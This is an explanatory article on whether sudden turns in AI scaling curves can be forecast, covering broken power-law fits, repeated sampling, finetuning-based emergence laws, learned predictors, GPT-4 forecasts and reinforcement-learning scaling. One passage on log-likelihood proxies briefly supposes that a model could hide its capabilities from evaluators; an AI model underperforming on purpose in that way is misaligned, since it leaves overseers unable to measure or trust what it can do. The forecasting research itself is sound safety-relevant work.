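More runs let a curve fit detect a wide break much further ahead, but they help far less when the break is abrupt. With ten runs, a fit can detect an abrupt break up to 9 percent beyond the current size, and even a million runs only extend that range to double the current size.

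The table also shows that if 1,000 runs reveal no visible bend, a forecaster can be fairly confident that there is no wide break of this size within 100 times the current scale. An abrupt break could still come at 1.5 times the current scale. A forecaster does not know the *f* of a break that hasn't happened yet, so a straight curve is evidence only against gradual turns.

### When noise is not simple scatter

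The calculation assumes that noise is ordinary scatter around an average. That assumption may be reasonable far from a turn, but experiments by Zhao and colleagues suggest it can fail near one, where runs split into successes and failures.

Suppose that failed runs have an error of 100 percent, successful ones have an error of 10 percent, and one run in a hundred succeeds. The average error falls by only 0.9 percentage points. With this split, individual runs vary by about 9 points rather than 5, so it takes about 400 runs to detect the fall at two standard errors, compared with about 120 under the simpler assumption. Looking at the runs separately would work better than watching the average, since one success among a few hundred failures would be obvious.

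Networks below a certain size may never succeed. In Zhao and colleagues' own addition task, single-layer networks solved sums of the trained lengths perfectly but failed on longer ones, however wide they were. If the chance of success is zero below some size, training more seeds there cannot show that it is about to rise, at least when the measure is accuracy.

This experiment differs from Caballero and colleagues', which varied the amount of data and tested ordinary four-digit sums. But it shows that a real curve can lack the faint early bend that a BNSL always has. If a curve lacks that bend, the run counts above are too low.

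### Seeing a bend without knowing where it leads

Detecting a departure from the old line is easier than forecasting the turn. Forecasting also requires estimating where the break lies (*d*) and how much steeper the curve will get (*c*), but early on, many different breaks produce nearly the same departure.

Write *u* for (*x*/*d*)^(1/*f*), which is small when *x* is well below the break. In natural logarithms, the distance between the curve and the old line is

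$$c f\log(1+u) = c f\left(u-\frac{u^2}{2}+\cdots\right)$$

Far from the break, only the first term matters, and it can be written as

$$\left(c\,f\,d^{-1/f}\right)x^{1/f}$$

The departure therefore grows as a power of *x*, and its rate of growth determines *f*. When the scale doubles, the departure doubles if *f* is 1, grows tenfold if *f* is 0.3 and grows 1,024-fold if *f* is 0.1. The other two constants appear only inside the bracket, so a modest break nearby and a large break farther away can give the bracket the same value and look alike early on.

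The wide break from before has *f* = 1, *c* = 0.9 and *d* at 1 million training examples. A break at 2 million examples with *c* = 1.76 gives exactly the same error at 100,000 examples, so no number of runs at that size can distinguish the two. At 50,000 examples, the curves differ by about 0.05 percent. With 5 percent noise, telling them apart there takes about 40,000 runs, even if the forecaster already knows *f*, the old line and the exact error at 100,000 examples.

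The two breaks give very different forecasts. One puts the turn at twice the scale of the other, and the slopes after the turn are 1.0 for the first break and 1.86 for the second. At 10 million examples, the first gives an error of 2.3 percent and the second gives 0.9 percent. A forecaster who needed two runs to detect a coming turn would need tens of thousands to estimate where it was or how much the slope would change.

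If two nearby future breaks have the same *f*, their early departures add up to a single curve of the same shape, so the forecaster also cannot tell them from one larger break.

Choosing the runs carefully improves predictions. In another experiment, Lee and colleagues started with four measurements from a curve and added each new one where the predictions from a version of their network were most uncertain. Its predictions for the rest of the curve improved steadily and were generally much better than those of rival methods. However, the network was predicting points between the measurements as well as beyond them, so the result does not show that a better choice of small runs can locate a later turn. The most informative runs for locating a turn are the ones nearest the break, where the second term in the series becomes large enough to separate *c* from *d*, but a forecaster doesn't know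 in advance where the break is.

### Why perfect data did not help more

The claim that a limit remains "even with infinitely many seeds" is mathematically odd. A BNSL curve is analytic, which means that near every point it equals a power series. Its exact values on any interval, however short, therefore determine the whole curve. In principle, exact values between 144 and 200 examples would determine the break at 415 and everything after it.

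Trefethen (2019), in *Quantifying the ill-conditioning of analytic continuation*, proves that if a function's known values have any error, however small, analyticity alone puts no limit on an extrapolation's error. A further assumption, such as an upper limit on the function's size, makes extrapolation possible but can leave it extremely sensitive to errors in those values. If the function is known to be analytic and bounded in a long strip around the line of extrapolation, the number of correct digits shrinks exponentially with distance along the strip. At about six half-widths, it has fallen by a factor of about 15,000. A forecaster who wants three correct digits there has to start with about 45,000.

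The strip lies in the complex plane, which adds an imaginary direction to the ordinary number line. On a natural-log axis, the BNSL formula breaks down at points π*f* above and below each break, so the strip is narrow when a break is abrupt. With *f* = 0.1, the half-width is at most 0.31, and Trefethen's example corresponds to a roughly sevenfold increase in scale. With *f* = 1, the same loss of digits occurs only after scale grows by a factor of several hundred million. This matches Caballero's distinction between wide and sharp breaks, although it describes the worst case for someone who knows little about the function.

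Demanet and Townsend (2016), in *Stable extrapolation of analytic functions*, work out the best achievable accuracy from imperfect, evenly spaced samples. One of their examples happens to be a broken power law:

$$y=\frac{1}{1+x^2}$$

This is a BNSL with no floor, a first slope of zero, and one break at *x* = 1, where *c* is 2 and *f* is 0.5. They suppose the forecaster has samples accurate to about 16 digits between −1 and 1, so the data stop exactly at the break. By their formula, the forecast has about four correct digits at *x* = 1.2 and no guaranteed accuracy at *x* = 1.41. They prove that no other method using the same information can do meaningfully better for functions of this kind.

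A BNSL fit can do better because it assumes a particular formula with a handful of constants, not just a smooth curve. In principle this makes perfect anticipation possible, but ordinary computer arithmetic limits it. In the example with *f* = 0.1 and data up to one tenth of the break, the first term of the departure is about 10⁻¹¹, which a computer that stores numbers to 16 digits can register. The second term, which separates *c* from *d*, is about 5 × 10⁻²² and is lost to rounding. Even with perfect data, the forecaster could learn that a sharp turn was coming but could not compute where.

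Rounding alone probably does not explain the simulation, though. Its smallest training set, of 144 examples, was already about a third of the way to the break. If the break had *f* = 0.1 and *c* = 0.9, by 360 examples the curve would be about 2 percent below the old line, a difference that a computer can store to many digits. Either the break in the addition curve is far more abrupt than that, or the fitting routine failed to use information in the points.

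The second explanation is plausible. Caballero and colleagues used SciPy, and they describe the simulation as recovering the constants as well as possible with a curve-fitting library of that kind. Such a routine adds up squared gaps, so a gap of one part in 10,000 adds only one part in 100 million to the total. Many wrong combinations of constants come so close to a perfect fit that the search can stop at one of them. Repeating the simulation with more digits and a stricter search would show how much of the limit is due to the method. The existing result is good evidence about what a standard fit can do, but it doesn't prove that points before 415 contain too little information.

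The main problem for real networks is that a forecaster who uses a faint trace must assume that the old power law is exact to the same precision, because any other small bend would look like the start of a break. If a slightly unsuitable learning rate raised the error at one size by 0.1 percent, the increase would be eight times the departure that a break with *f* = 0.3 leaves at one tenth of its scale. Averaging over seeds would not remove the increase, since every run at that size has the same learning rate.

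Demanet and Townsend draw a related distinction between fixed disturbances and independent random noise. Once there are enough samples, adding more does not reduce the error from a fixed disturbance. More samples do reduce the error from random noise, but only with the square root of their number. Running more seeds can therefore slowly average out random scatter, but it can't correct the error from a slightly wrong formula.

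### Can the formula say when the next break will come?

After the interview with Caballero appeared on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that the formula may describe a given set of scaling regimes but cannot predict when the next break will occur. Caballero replied that it can if the break's *f* is large enough, though this requires a very large number of seeds. He agreed that it cannot if *f* is small enough, and suggested that readers vary *f* in the paper's plotting code to see the effect.

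He is right that a wide break leaves a trace, and with *f* = 1 the trace is large enough to detect from a factor of ten away. But the objection was about *when* the break will come, and on that point it largely holds even for wide breaks. In the example above, two runs were enough to reveal the bend, but distinguishing a break at 1 million examples from one at 2 million took about 40,000 runs. Caballero concedes much of this in his remark about the number of seeds.

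Another reader questioned whether forecasters can rely on the sharpness of breaks. The formula has a separate *f* for every break and no rule connecting them, so a curve that has turned gently once may turn abruptly the next time. Comparing the breaks in many curves for similar tasks might reveal such a rule. Without one, a forecaster cannot tell in advance whether the next turn will be gentle enough to give warning.

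Michaël Trazzi's written highlights of the interview go further than Caballero's reply. They suggest that a forecaster might predict several future breaks if all of them are very wide, because each one overlaps with the next and affects the points already measured. The overlap carries information about later breaks, but it also mixes their effects, which makes each break harder to locate.

In the highlights, Trazzi admits that the claim depends heavily on having enough training runs, especially for large models. As of November 2022, he considered the method of purely theoretical interest for large language models. He adds that extremely sharp breaks require so many seeds that predicting them from earlier points is practically impossible. When a discussion turned to extrapolating the performance of future GPT models, Caballero referred readers to the part of his paper that sets out the limits.

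## Can other measurements give earlier warning?

A model can be changing while its score stays flat. Curve fits use only the score, so they have almost no information about an abrupt turn before it happens. A forecaster can instead measure how much probability the model gives to the right answer, how often it succeeds in 100,000 attempts, how well it does after some extra training, or what its internal parts are doing. Several teams have used these measurements to detect changes while scores were flat. It has been much harder to predict from those changes where the score will start to rise sharply.

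### The probability of the right answer

On some language tasks where accuracy stayed at chance, the log-likelihood of the correct answer (the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to it) rose smoothly as models grew. In 2022 some alignment researchers took this as a hopeful sign about the turn Soares had predicted, and argued that an abrupt change in behavior may result from a gradual change in what the network has learned. If so, developers could track the gradual change and predict a behavior before any model was capable of it.

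Skeptics replied that a smooth line does not show where accuracy will jump. Suppose a small model answering a two-option question assigns 1 percent probability to the right option, 1.5 percent to the wrong one, and the rest to text that isn't an answer. A larger model assigns the right option 20 percent and the wrong one 30 percent. The right option's probability has grown twentyfold, but the model still gets the question wrong, because it has learned what an answer looks like and nothing about which one is correct. The ratio between the two options' probabilities is more relevant, but it hasn't changed, so it gives no warning either.

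The trends can also break. In the results that inspired the proposal, the log-likelihood of wrong answers stopped following its earlier trend, and the log-likelihood of right answers might do the same.

Another objection concerned abilities that have no single correct answer. For an arithmetic problem, a researcher can compute the probability that a model gives the right answer. But a model could hide its capabilities from evaluators in countless ways, so there is no single text whose probability a researcher could track. One suggestion was to treat a reversal as a warning sign, for example if the probability of some dangerous behavior rises steadily with scale and then starts to fall.

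Later tests partly supported the skeptics. On the two exams that Du and colleagues studied, the probability of the right option began to rise at the same threshold as accuracy, so it would not have given earlier warning. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) also found that performance still jumped on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, when they used a continuous measure based on probability.

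*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* describes some recent methods that forecast in two steps. They predict an intermediate quantity, such as the loss or the probability of the correct answer, and then convert it to accuracy. A forecaster can fit the conversion only to models whose accuracy has already begun to change, but before a turn, every available model is still on the flat part of the accuracy curve.

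### Counting rare successes

The probability a model assigns to one reference answer is a poor guide to success when many answers would be correct. A programming problem has many correct solutions, and a model can produce even the string "123" as several different token sequences. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) therefore measures success directly. Its method, PassUntil, samples a model's answers to the same question and checks each one until a set number, *r*, are correct. If that takes *K* attempts, the estimated success rate is *r*/*K*.

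Hu and colleagues set *r* to 1 or 2 and capped the attempts at about 100,000, which let them detect success rates near 1 in 100,000. An ordinary test with one attempt per question would give a model with such a low success rate a score of zero.

The estimate is too high on average when *r* is this small, because a lucky early success raises it sharply. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, the average estimate is about nine times the true rate when sampling stops at the first success, and about twice the true rate when it stops at the second. With *r* = 1, the bias grows as the true rate shrinks, which can make improvement among the smallest models look slower than it is.

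To forecast from these rates, Hu and colleagues assumed that the loss on every token of the right answer falls as a power law with the same slope *α* and no floor. For a model with *N* parameters, the success rate *P* is then

$$P = e^{-cN^{-\alpha}}, \qquad \log(-\log P) = \log c - \alpha \log N$$

This is the formula Schaeffer and colleagues used to explain apparent jumps, with the length of the answer absorbed into *c*. The second version is a straight line, which a forecaster can fit to results from small models and extend to larger ones. The example below uses invented constants, in which a model with 30 million parameters succeeds once in 100,000 attempts and *α* is 0.3.

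| Parameters | Success rate | Expected score on 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 0.001% | 0.001 |
| 100 million | 0.033% | 0.03 |
| 300 million | 0.31% | 0.3 |
| 1 billion | 1.8% | 1.8 |
| 2.4 billion | 4.5% | 4.5 |
| 24 billion | 21% | 21 |

On an ordinary 100-question test, each of the first three models would probably score zero, so the ability would seem to appear at around a billion parameters. Repeated sampling would show the success rate growing about 300-fold before that.

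Hu and colleagues tested the method on two series of models, one trained on computer code and one on code mixed with other text. They used results from models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters to predict those of a model with 2.4 billion. The tests were HumanEval (writing short programs), Date Understanding and Emoji Movie, in which the model names a film from a string of emoji. Researchers had often cited Emoji Movie as an example of sudden emergence.

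A single line fitted to the average score can mislead, because a model may already solve the easy questions almost every time while still failing the hard ones. The team therefore also fitted a separate curve to each question and averaged the predictions. The small models solved some hard questions too rarely to fit a curve. For those, the team predicted the larger model's loss on the reference answer and converted it to a success rate, using the relationship between loss and success rate on easier questions.

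| Test | Actual success rate | Predicted, one line for the test | Predicted, one curve per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, first series | 5.990% | 6.550% | 5.987% |
| HumanEval, second series | 4.279% | 5.191% | 4.402% |
| Date Understanding, second series | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji Movie, second series | 0.2608% | 0.2381% | 0.3112% |

The abstract highlights the first row, where the question-by-question forecast was off by 0.05 percent of the true value. That accuracy was probably partly luck, since the same method was off by 2.9, 1.7 and 19 percent on the other rows. On Emoji Movie it did worse than the single line, which was off by 9 percent.

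These forecasts are good, but they extrapolate only a short distance. The predicted model had 1.6 times as many parameters as the largest one in the fit and, because the training text grew in proportion, used roughly 2.6 times as much compute. On two of the three tests, it was still on the flat part of the ordinary curve. A success rate of 0.26 percent on Emoji Movie would look like zero with only one attempt per question. The experiment shows that a hidden trend continued a little further, but not whether the method can predict a takeoff. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try models with 10 billion parameters or more.

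PassUntil also doesn't work on multiple-choice tests, because a model guessing among four options is right a quarter of the time, which hides the small gains the method is meant to detect.

Sorting multiple-choice questions by difficulty may reveal trends that repeated sampling cannot. Suppose that over three model sizes the score on easy questions rises from 30 to 35 to 40 percent, while the score on hard ones falls from 20 to 15 to 10 percent because larger models choose tempting wrong options more often. With equal numbers of each, the average stays at 25 percent. A forecaster who fits the groups separately can extend both trends and average the results. But if the score on hard questions later starts to rise, the average will turn upward too, and the forecaster has to predict the model size at which that reversal happens, which has the same difficulties as predicting any other break.

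### When the hidden trend turns too

Some tasks showed a turn even when measured with PassUntil. In the formula above, −log *P* is the total loss on the right answer, so plotting its logarithm against log *N* gives a log-log plot of loss against model size. If the line bends downward, the loss has begun to fall faster with each doubling of size, which is a turn under a continuous measure. Hu and colleagues call this accelerated emergence.

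They looked for it in eight BIG-Bench tasks with deliberately unnatural patterns, which a model has to pick up from four examples in its prompt. On five tasks, the curve bent downward throughout. On the other three, the smallest models never succeeded within 100,000 attempts, so the curves had missing points. Each task had only 20 test questions, so the exact shapes of the curves are uncertain.

Hu and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, reasoning in several steps slows a model's progress, although it is a common explanation for sudden abilities. When a model must get every step right, the losses of the steps add up, and the step that improves most slowly eventually dominates the sum.

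They propose instead that a network may contain several circuits (groups of internal parts that together do one job), any of which can solve the task, so success depends on whichever works best. Suppose the first circuit's loss is 8*N*^(−0.1) and the second's is 30*N*^(−0.6), where *N* is the size relative to the smallest model. At the smallest size, the first succeeds about once in 3,000 attempts and the second about once in 10 trillion. At 10 times that size, the first succeeds 0.17 percent of the time and the second 0.05 percent. At 100 times, the rates are 0.6 percent and 15 percent. The second circuit overtakes the first at about 14 times the smallest size, and there the slope of the loss changes from 0.1 to 0.6.

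In this example, no realistic amount of sampling from the smallest model would reveal the second circuit. Repeated sampling can measure a weak ability precisely, but it mostly measures the mechanism that produces the small model's few successes. A different mechanism may produce most of the successes in larger models.

The evidence for the two-circuit explanation is thin. It fitted the measured curves better than the straight line did, but we should expect a closer fit because it has four constants instead of two. Hu and colleagues call their check superficial and point out that they fitted these curves but did not predict any of them. They warn that a curve fitted to the early stage of an ability might fail once a stronger, unknown circuit takes over.

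### Watching the mechanism

The idea of competing circuits comes from research on grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training examples and only later learns to solve new ones. In the explanation Hu and colleagues draw on, one circuit memorizes and another generalizes, and grokking occurs when the generalizing circuit becomes the more efficient one.

Measuring the generalizing circuit on its own might show progress while accuracy on new examples is still flat. Neel Nanda and colleagues developed progress measures of this kind for networks learning modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. But they found the measures only after working out the mechanism, which limits their use as warnings. A researcher has to know what a circuit does before tracking its growth, and usually learns this by studying a network that already has it. The measure can then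 help with another network that learns the same task in the same way, but not with an ability that no network has yet acquired.

Even a well-understood internal change may give no early warning. In the Pythia models that Baherwani and colleagues examined, the attention patterns changed at the same checkpoint as the jump in success. The change helped explain the jump but gave no earlier warning of it. More frequent checkpoints might have separated the two, though perhaps by only a short stretch of training.

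Proxy tasks don't require understanding a mechanism. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes them as simpler, smaller evaluations whose results correlate strongly with abilities that emerge later. But to establish the correlation, researchers need some models that already have the ability, or have to assume that a correlation found on other tasks also applies to this one. The survey also describes a study that found emergent abilities harder to predict than others, though not entirely unpredictable.

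### Bringing the turn forward by finetuning

Snell and colleagues found that finetuning, which is extra training on examples of one task, can produce the turn early, in models too weak to show it otherwise. A model that scores at chance with a few examples in its prompt may do much better after finetuning. With more finetuning examples, even weaker models can show this improvement.

They plot the score against pretraining loss *L*, which falls as models improve, and describe the curve with two straight pieces:

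$$\text{score} = A\,\max(E-L,\,0) + B$$

Here *B* is the score at chance, *A* is the rate of improvement after the turn and *E* is the loss at which the turn comes. Finetuning raises *E*, so that weaker models pass the threshold. Snell and colleagues finetune copies of a small model on subsets of different sizes and fit what they call an emergence law for the relation between *E* and the number of finetuning examples *D*:

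$$E(D) = k\,(\log D)^{\alpha} + C$$

To predict the turn for models without finetuning, they set *D* to the number of examples in an ordinary prompt.

Suppose that *k* is 0.05, *α* is 1 and *C* is 1.8. The turn then comes at a loss of 2.25 with 8,000 finetuning examples, 2.11 with 500, and 1.88 with the five examples of an ordinary prompt. A developer whose best model has a loss of 2.0 can observe the first two turns but must extrapolate to the third. Snell and colleagues gave the smallest subsets more weight in the fit because they lie closest to the target. The smallest useful subsets often contained a few hundred examples.

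The method takes fairly little compute because the developer does not need to train a separate model for each point. At equal pretraining loss, models of different sizes did about equally well, both before and after finetuning, so the developer can use copies saved during one training run instead of a series of smaller models.

The main test used OpenLLaMA, a family of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, and four benchmarks: MMLU, CommonsenseQA, GSM8K (grade-school mathematics problems) and CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical). The 3-billion-parameter copies scored at or near chance on all four, while the larger models rose above chance by the end of training. Snell and colleagues fitted their law to the 3-billion-parameter copies alone. They counted a prediction as successful if it came within 0.1 nats (the unit of loss when logarithms are natural) of the true turning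 point, and all four predictions did.

They then removed the best copies from the fit, a few at a time, to see how early the method would still work. On MMLU it succeeded with models trained on about 10²² FLOPs, while the first model above chance had used about 5 × 10²². They put this lead, as a ratio of compute, at 4.3 for MMLU, 3.9 for GSM8K, 2.3 for CoLA and 1.9 for CommonsenseQA. The GSM8K figure comes from the earliest successful forecast, although another that used somewhat better models narrowly failed.

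This counts as anticipating a break in the strict sense, because the forecast used essentially no models from beyond the turn. Curve fitting could not do this in the four-digit addition experiment, even with noise-free simulated data. However, the finetuning method predicts only where the turn will come. Its straight line after the turn marks the bend, and Snell and colleagues do not present it as an accurate forecast of later performance.

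The test also benefited from some hindsight, because the larger models already existed and Snell and colleagues compared versions of the emergence law on the same four benchmarks they used to judge it. A version with *D* in place of log *D* generally predicted worse. A developer with a new task would have to choose the formula without such a check. Other choices, such as the exact value of *D* for an ordinary prompt, made little difference.

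The same work includes one forecast about models that did not exist. On APPS, a difficult programming benchmark, Meta's LLaMA 2 models scored only 0.04 percent at 7 and 13 billion parameters and 0.16 percent at 70 billion. Snell and colleagues finetuned all three on subsets of APPS and predicted that the turn would come 0.15 nats beyond the largest model. They converted this to about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They could not check the prediction because that would take a much larger model trained on the same data.

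The conversion also shows that the 0.1-nat tolerance can be generous. If 0.15 nats corresponds to a 4.6-fold increase in parameters, 0.1 nats corresponds to more than a twofold increase at that scale. Loss falls faster with size among small models, so the tolerance was tighter in the OpenLLaMA tests.

Nobody knows why finetuning moves the turn. It may speed up a change that would otherwise come later, or it may bring out an ability the model already has but does not use. In the second case, a flat score partly reflects how researchers tested the model. Snell and colleagues warn that the law may fail for different architectures and training methods, and for agents that have to combine many skills, since finetuning on one task may not help such agents much. If every small model stays at chance even after finetuning, there is no turn for the method to track.

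Finetuning did help predict which of two training datasets would lead to an earlier turn. The two versions of OpenLLaMA differ only in their training text, and the second version's MMLU turn came at a higher loss on a shared validation text, meaning in weaker models. The emergence law predicted that order from the 3-billion-parameter models. A developer could use such a forecast to compare datasets without training large models on each.

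### Learning from other training runs

A forecaster could also train a network on the training histories of many models instead of fitting a formula. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* introduces such a network, NeuNeu, with 19.5 million parameters. Its inputs are the accuracies measured so far in a training run, the compute used between them, and the probabilities that the language model assigns to 256,000 tokens of ordinary text. The individual probabilities may matter because two models with the same average loss can be good at predicting different tokens. NeuNeu predicts a range for the accuracy at a chosen later point in training.

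NeuNeu's training data came from 144 runs of language models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters. Each run was scored on 66 tasks, which gave 9,504 accuracy curves. In the tests, NeuNeu received the first 20 percent of a new run and predicted the rest. Its predictions were off by 1.99 percentage points on average, compared with 3.56 for a logistic curve that converts average loss to accuracy. It also predicted well for Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters and for tasks left out of its training. The ranges meant to contain 80 percent of the results contained 77.6 percent.

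The table gives the average error, in percentage points, on some of the tasks. "Task average" always predicts the mean accuracy from the training runs, and "history only" is a version of the predictor without the token probabilities.

| Task | Task average | BNSL | History only | NeuNeu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 6.59 | 2.91 | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| ARC-Easy | 7.87 | 6.50 | 2.18 | 1.91 |
| BoolQ | 7.03 | 5.18 | 5.69 | 5.28 |
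| MMLU | 3.87 | 4.00 | 2.11 | 2.02 |

In this comparison, the paper fitted BNSL to pairs of loss and accuracy from the training runs, then supplied the true future loss of each new run but none of that run's accuracies. The other two predictors had the early accuracies but not the future loss. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well BNSL extrapolates a single curve, which is its usual use.

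About 90 percent of NeuNeu's gain over the logistic curve came from learning from accuracy histories, and about 10 percent came from token probabilities. Adding average loss to the accuracy history did not improve the predictions. The accuracy history is flat before a sharp turn, so the most useful input gives little warning of one.

The paper reports no separate results for sudden jumps, and a low average error is possible even when a predictor misses one. If a predictor missed a 30-point jump on one of 66 tasks and was perfect on the others, its average error at that point would be under half a percentage point. NeuNeu also forecasts the rest of a run already under way, which is a different problem from predicting how a larger model will perform before its training starts.

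### How much notice did each method give?

The reach of these methods is hard to compare directly, because each team extended a different quantity.

| Test | How far ahead | Did the forecast cross a turn? | Was the result already available? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling (Hu and colleagues) | 1.6× the parameters, about 2.6× the compute | No, success rates stayed at 6% or below | The team says it could predict before training, but published forecast and result together |
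| Finetuning, four benchmarks (Snell and colleagues) | 1.9× to 4.3× the compute | Yes | Yes |
| Finetuning, APPS (Snell and colleagues) | About 4.6× the parameters | Unknown | No, and the team could not check it |
| Trained predictor (*Neural Neural Scaling Laws*) | From the first 20% of a run to its end | No separate test | Yes, the runs had finished |

Finetuning has the best record of the three methods. A lead of about four times the compute could help a developer who increases compute in small steps and tests at each one, but one who trains each model with ten times the compute of the last could pass the turn in a single step. OpenAI has forecast some results across a far wider gap in compute, but Snell and colleagues note that the smaller models already scored above chance on those tasks.

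The retrospective tests also provide little evidence about how often the method predicts a turn that doesn't happen. Snell and colleagues chose their four benchmarks because larger models were known to rise above chance on them. Measuring the false alarm rate would require applying the method to tasks chosen without that knowledge, recording the forecasts, and then training the larger models.

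## Can turns be forecast in frontier models and in harmful behaviour?

In the 2022 interview, Caballero said a forecast needs anywhere from ten to thousands of seeds. But frontier developers usually train their largest model only once. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says that even extensive tuning is not feasible for a run of that size.

Smaller trial runs are cheaper, but a forecaster needs more of them. Take the wide break from the earlier calculations, where the slope rises from 0.1 to 1.0, *f* is 1 and single runs scatter by 5 percent. Suppose the break lies exactly at the size of the planned run, scale means compute, and the forecaster already knows the old line. Detecting the bend then costs:

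| Size of each trial run | Runs needed | Total cost, in planned runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10 of the planned run | 2 | 0.2 |
| 1/100 | about 126 | 1.3 |
| 1/1,000 | about 12,400 | 12 |

The number of runs grows with the square of the distance to the break, while the cost of each run falls only in proportion to its size. Very small trials therefore cost more in total than the planned model. With *f* = 0.3, detection from one tenth of the scale takes about 640,000 runs, which together cost as much as 64,000 planned models. Caballero and colleagues also found that results vary more between seeds when researchers scale parameters than when they scale, for example, training data.

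In practice, developers fit a simple formula to a few runs and assume that no break lies between those runs and the final model.

### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final loss by fitting a power law with a floor to the losses of models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using partial results, and reported that the final loss matched closely. It measured loss on its own code, which it had kept out of the training data.

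OpenAI also registered forecasts for HumanEval, the programming test, before training finished. The smaller models had used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. If *P* is the share of attempts at a problem that succeed and *C* is compute, the formula was

$$-\,\text{average of } \log P = \alpha\,C^{-k}$$

This formula has the same form as the one Hu and colleagues used for repeated sampling, with compute in place of parameters. As an invented example, suppose the left side is 3 at a thousandth of the full model's compute and *k* is 0.1. The left side then falls to about 1.5 for the full model, and the typical success rate rises from 5 to 22 percent.

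OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It published the plot for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. It said the forecasts for the other five groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

OpenAI's forecast is still a rare case of a developer committing to a capability forecast before seeing the result. Caballero and colleagues later extrapolated GPT-4's coding performance across an even wider gap in compute, but only after OpenAI had published the result. However, OpenAI's forecast did not test whether the company could foresee a turn, because the method only works on problems that every model in the fit solves at least once, given enough attempts. A sudden ability would appear on problems that small models never solve, where the formula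 cannot be fitted.

The same report includes a turn that a simple extrapolation would have missed. On Hindsight Neglect, a task about judging whether a bet was wise regardless of how it turned out, larger models had done worse than smaller ones. GPT-4 reversed the trend, and OpenAI gave this as an example of a capability that remains hard to predict. A broken power law could fit the reversal, but the falling scores of the smaller models did not show where it would occur.

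OpenAI said it planned to register forecasts for various capabilities before training large models, and hoped others would do the same. Three years later, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes the model's improvement as predictable and reports that the company fitted a scaling law to a series of small models, but it gives no forecast that a reader could compare with the outcome.

Apollo Research's *All Science Papers* summarizes a forecast, made outside the AI developers, of how well agents would do on SWE-Bench Verified, which tests whether they can fix real software bugs. The researchers compared six methods on 38 past models, then used one that predicts a model's rating in head-to-head comparisons from its release date and converts that rating into a benchmark score. They predicted that in early 2026, agents with little task-specific engineering would succeed on about 54 percent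 of tasks and the best-equipped agents on about 85 percent. This method needs no trial runs, but it assumes that progress will continue at its earlier pace.

### Forecasting the gains from reinforcement learning

Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes the rewarded responses more likely. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, tried to make this stage as predictable as earlier training. Their formula for the average success rate *R* after an amount of compute *C* is

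$$R_C - R_0 = \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here *R*₀ is the starting success rate, *A* is the ceiling, *C*<sub>mid</sub> is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and *B* sets how steeply it improves. The curve is S-shaped on a logarithmic compute axis. The distance left to the ceiling is

$$A-R_C = \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C/C_{\text{mid}})^B}$$

which is a one-break BNSL. Its first slope is zero, its second slope is *B*, the break lies at *C*<sub>mid</sub>, and the sharpness constant *f* is 1/*B*. In one set of fits, *B* was about 2 for the team's preferred method, ScaleRL, which makes *f* about 0.5. The formula therefore contains a left turn, from almost no progress to rapid progress toward the ceiling.

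For their longest run, Khatri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours (one graphics processor working for one hour) and extended it to 100,000. When they continued training, the results followed the extended curve closely. For a larger model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours gave good predictions up to 45,000.

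These are forecasts for real language models on a realistic budget, but they don't predict a turn. The fits leave out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours because including the earliest results made them less stable. A forecast that starts late can also be easy. If the midpoint came at 10,000 GPU-hours and *B* were 2, the model would have made 96 percent of its gain by 50,000 hours and 99 percent by 100,000. Predicting no further change after 50,000 hours would be wrong by only 3 percent of the total gain at 100,000.

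Early results cannot show whether a run has a high ceiling or an early midpoint. Suppose two runs have *B* = 2, and one will eventually gain 40 percentage points and reach its midpoint at 10,000 GPU-hours, while the other will gain 10 points and reach its midpoint at 5,000. After 1,000 hours, the first has gained 0.40 points and the second 0.38. Khatri and colleagues tested their models on 1,000 problems with 16 attempts each. At a success rate of 30 percent, chance alone would move a score on this test by about 0.4 points, so the test could not distinguish the two runs.

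The curves are more useful for comparing methods once improvement is well under way. Some methods that led at small compute budgets had lower ceilings. One change, computing the model's final outputs with higher numerical precision, raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Three repeat runs of ScaleRL gave ceilings within about 0.02 of one another, which suggests that a difference of 0.09 between methods is real. Three runs are enough to detect differences this large, but they would not reveal the faint early signs of a sharp break.

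Khatri and colleagues mainly forecast scores on problems of the same kind as the training set. In runs that used small batches of problems, those scores kept improving while scores on separate benchmarks stalled. They report that their extrapolated curves matched later results for stable methods, but some other methods they tried became unstable as training went on.

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested such curves on other models and tasks. The fitted curves predicted later performance better for some mixes of training problems and some test subjects than for others. They also trained one Qwen and one Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both models improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. A developer therefore can't assume that a forecast for one model family applies to another, even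 with identical training data.

A rising success rate can also hide a fall in the range of problems a model can solve. After training, Cheng and colleagues' models usually solved more problems than the original models on the first attempt, but fewer within 1,024 attempts. But on BoxNet, a task the Qwen model had rarely solved before training, its success rate rose both on the first attempt (from 3.8 to 9.9 percent) and within 1,024 attempts (from 34 to 51 percent).

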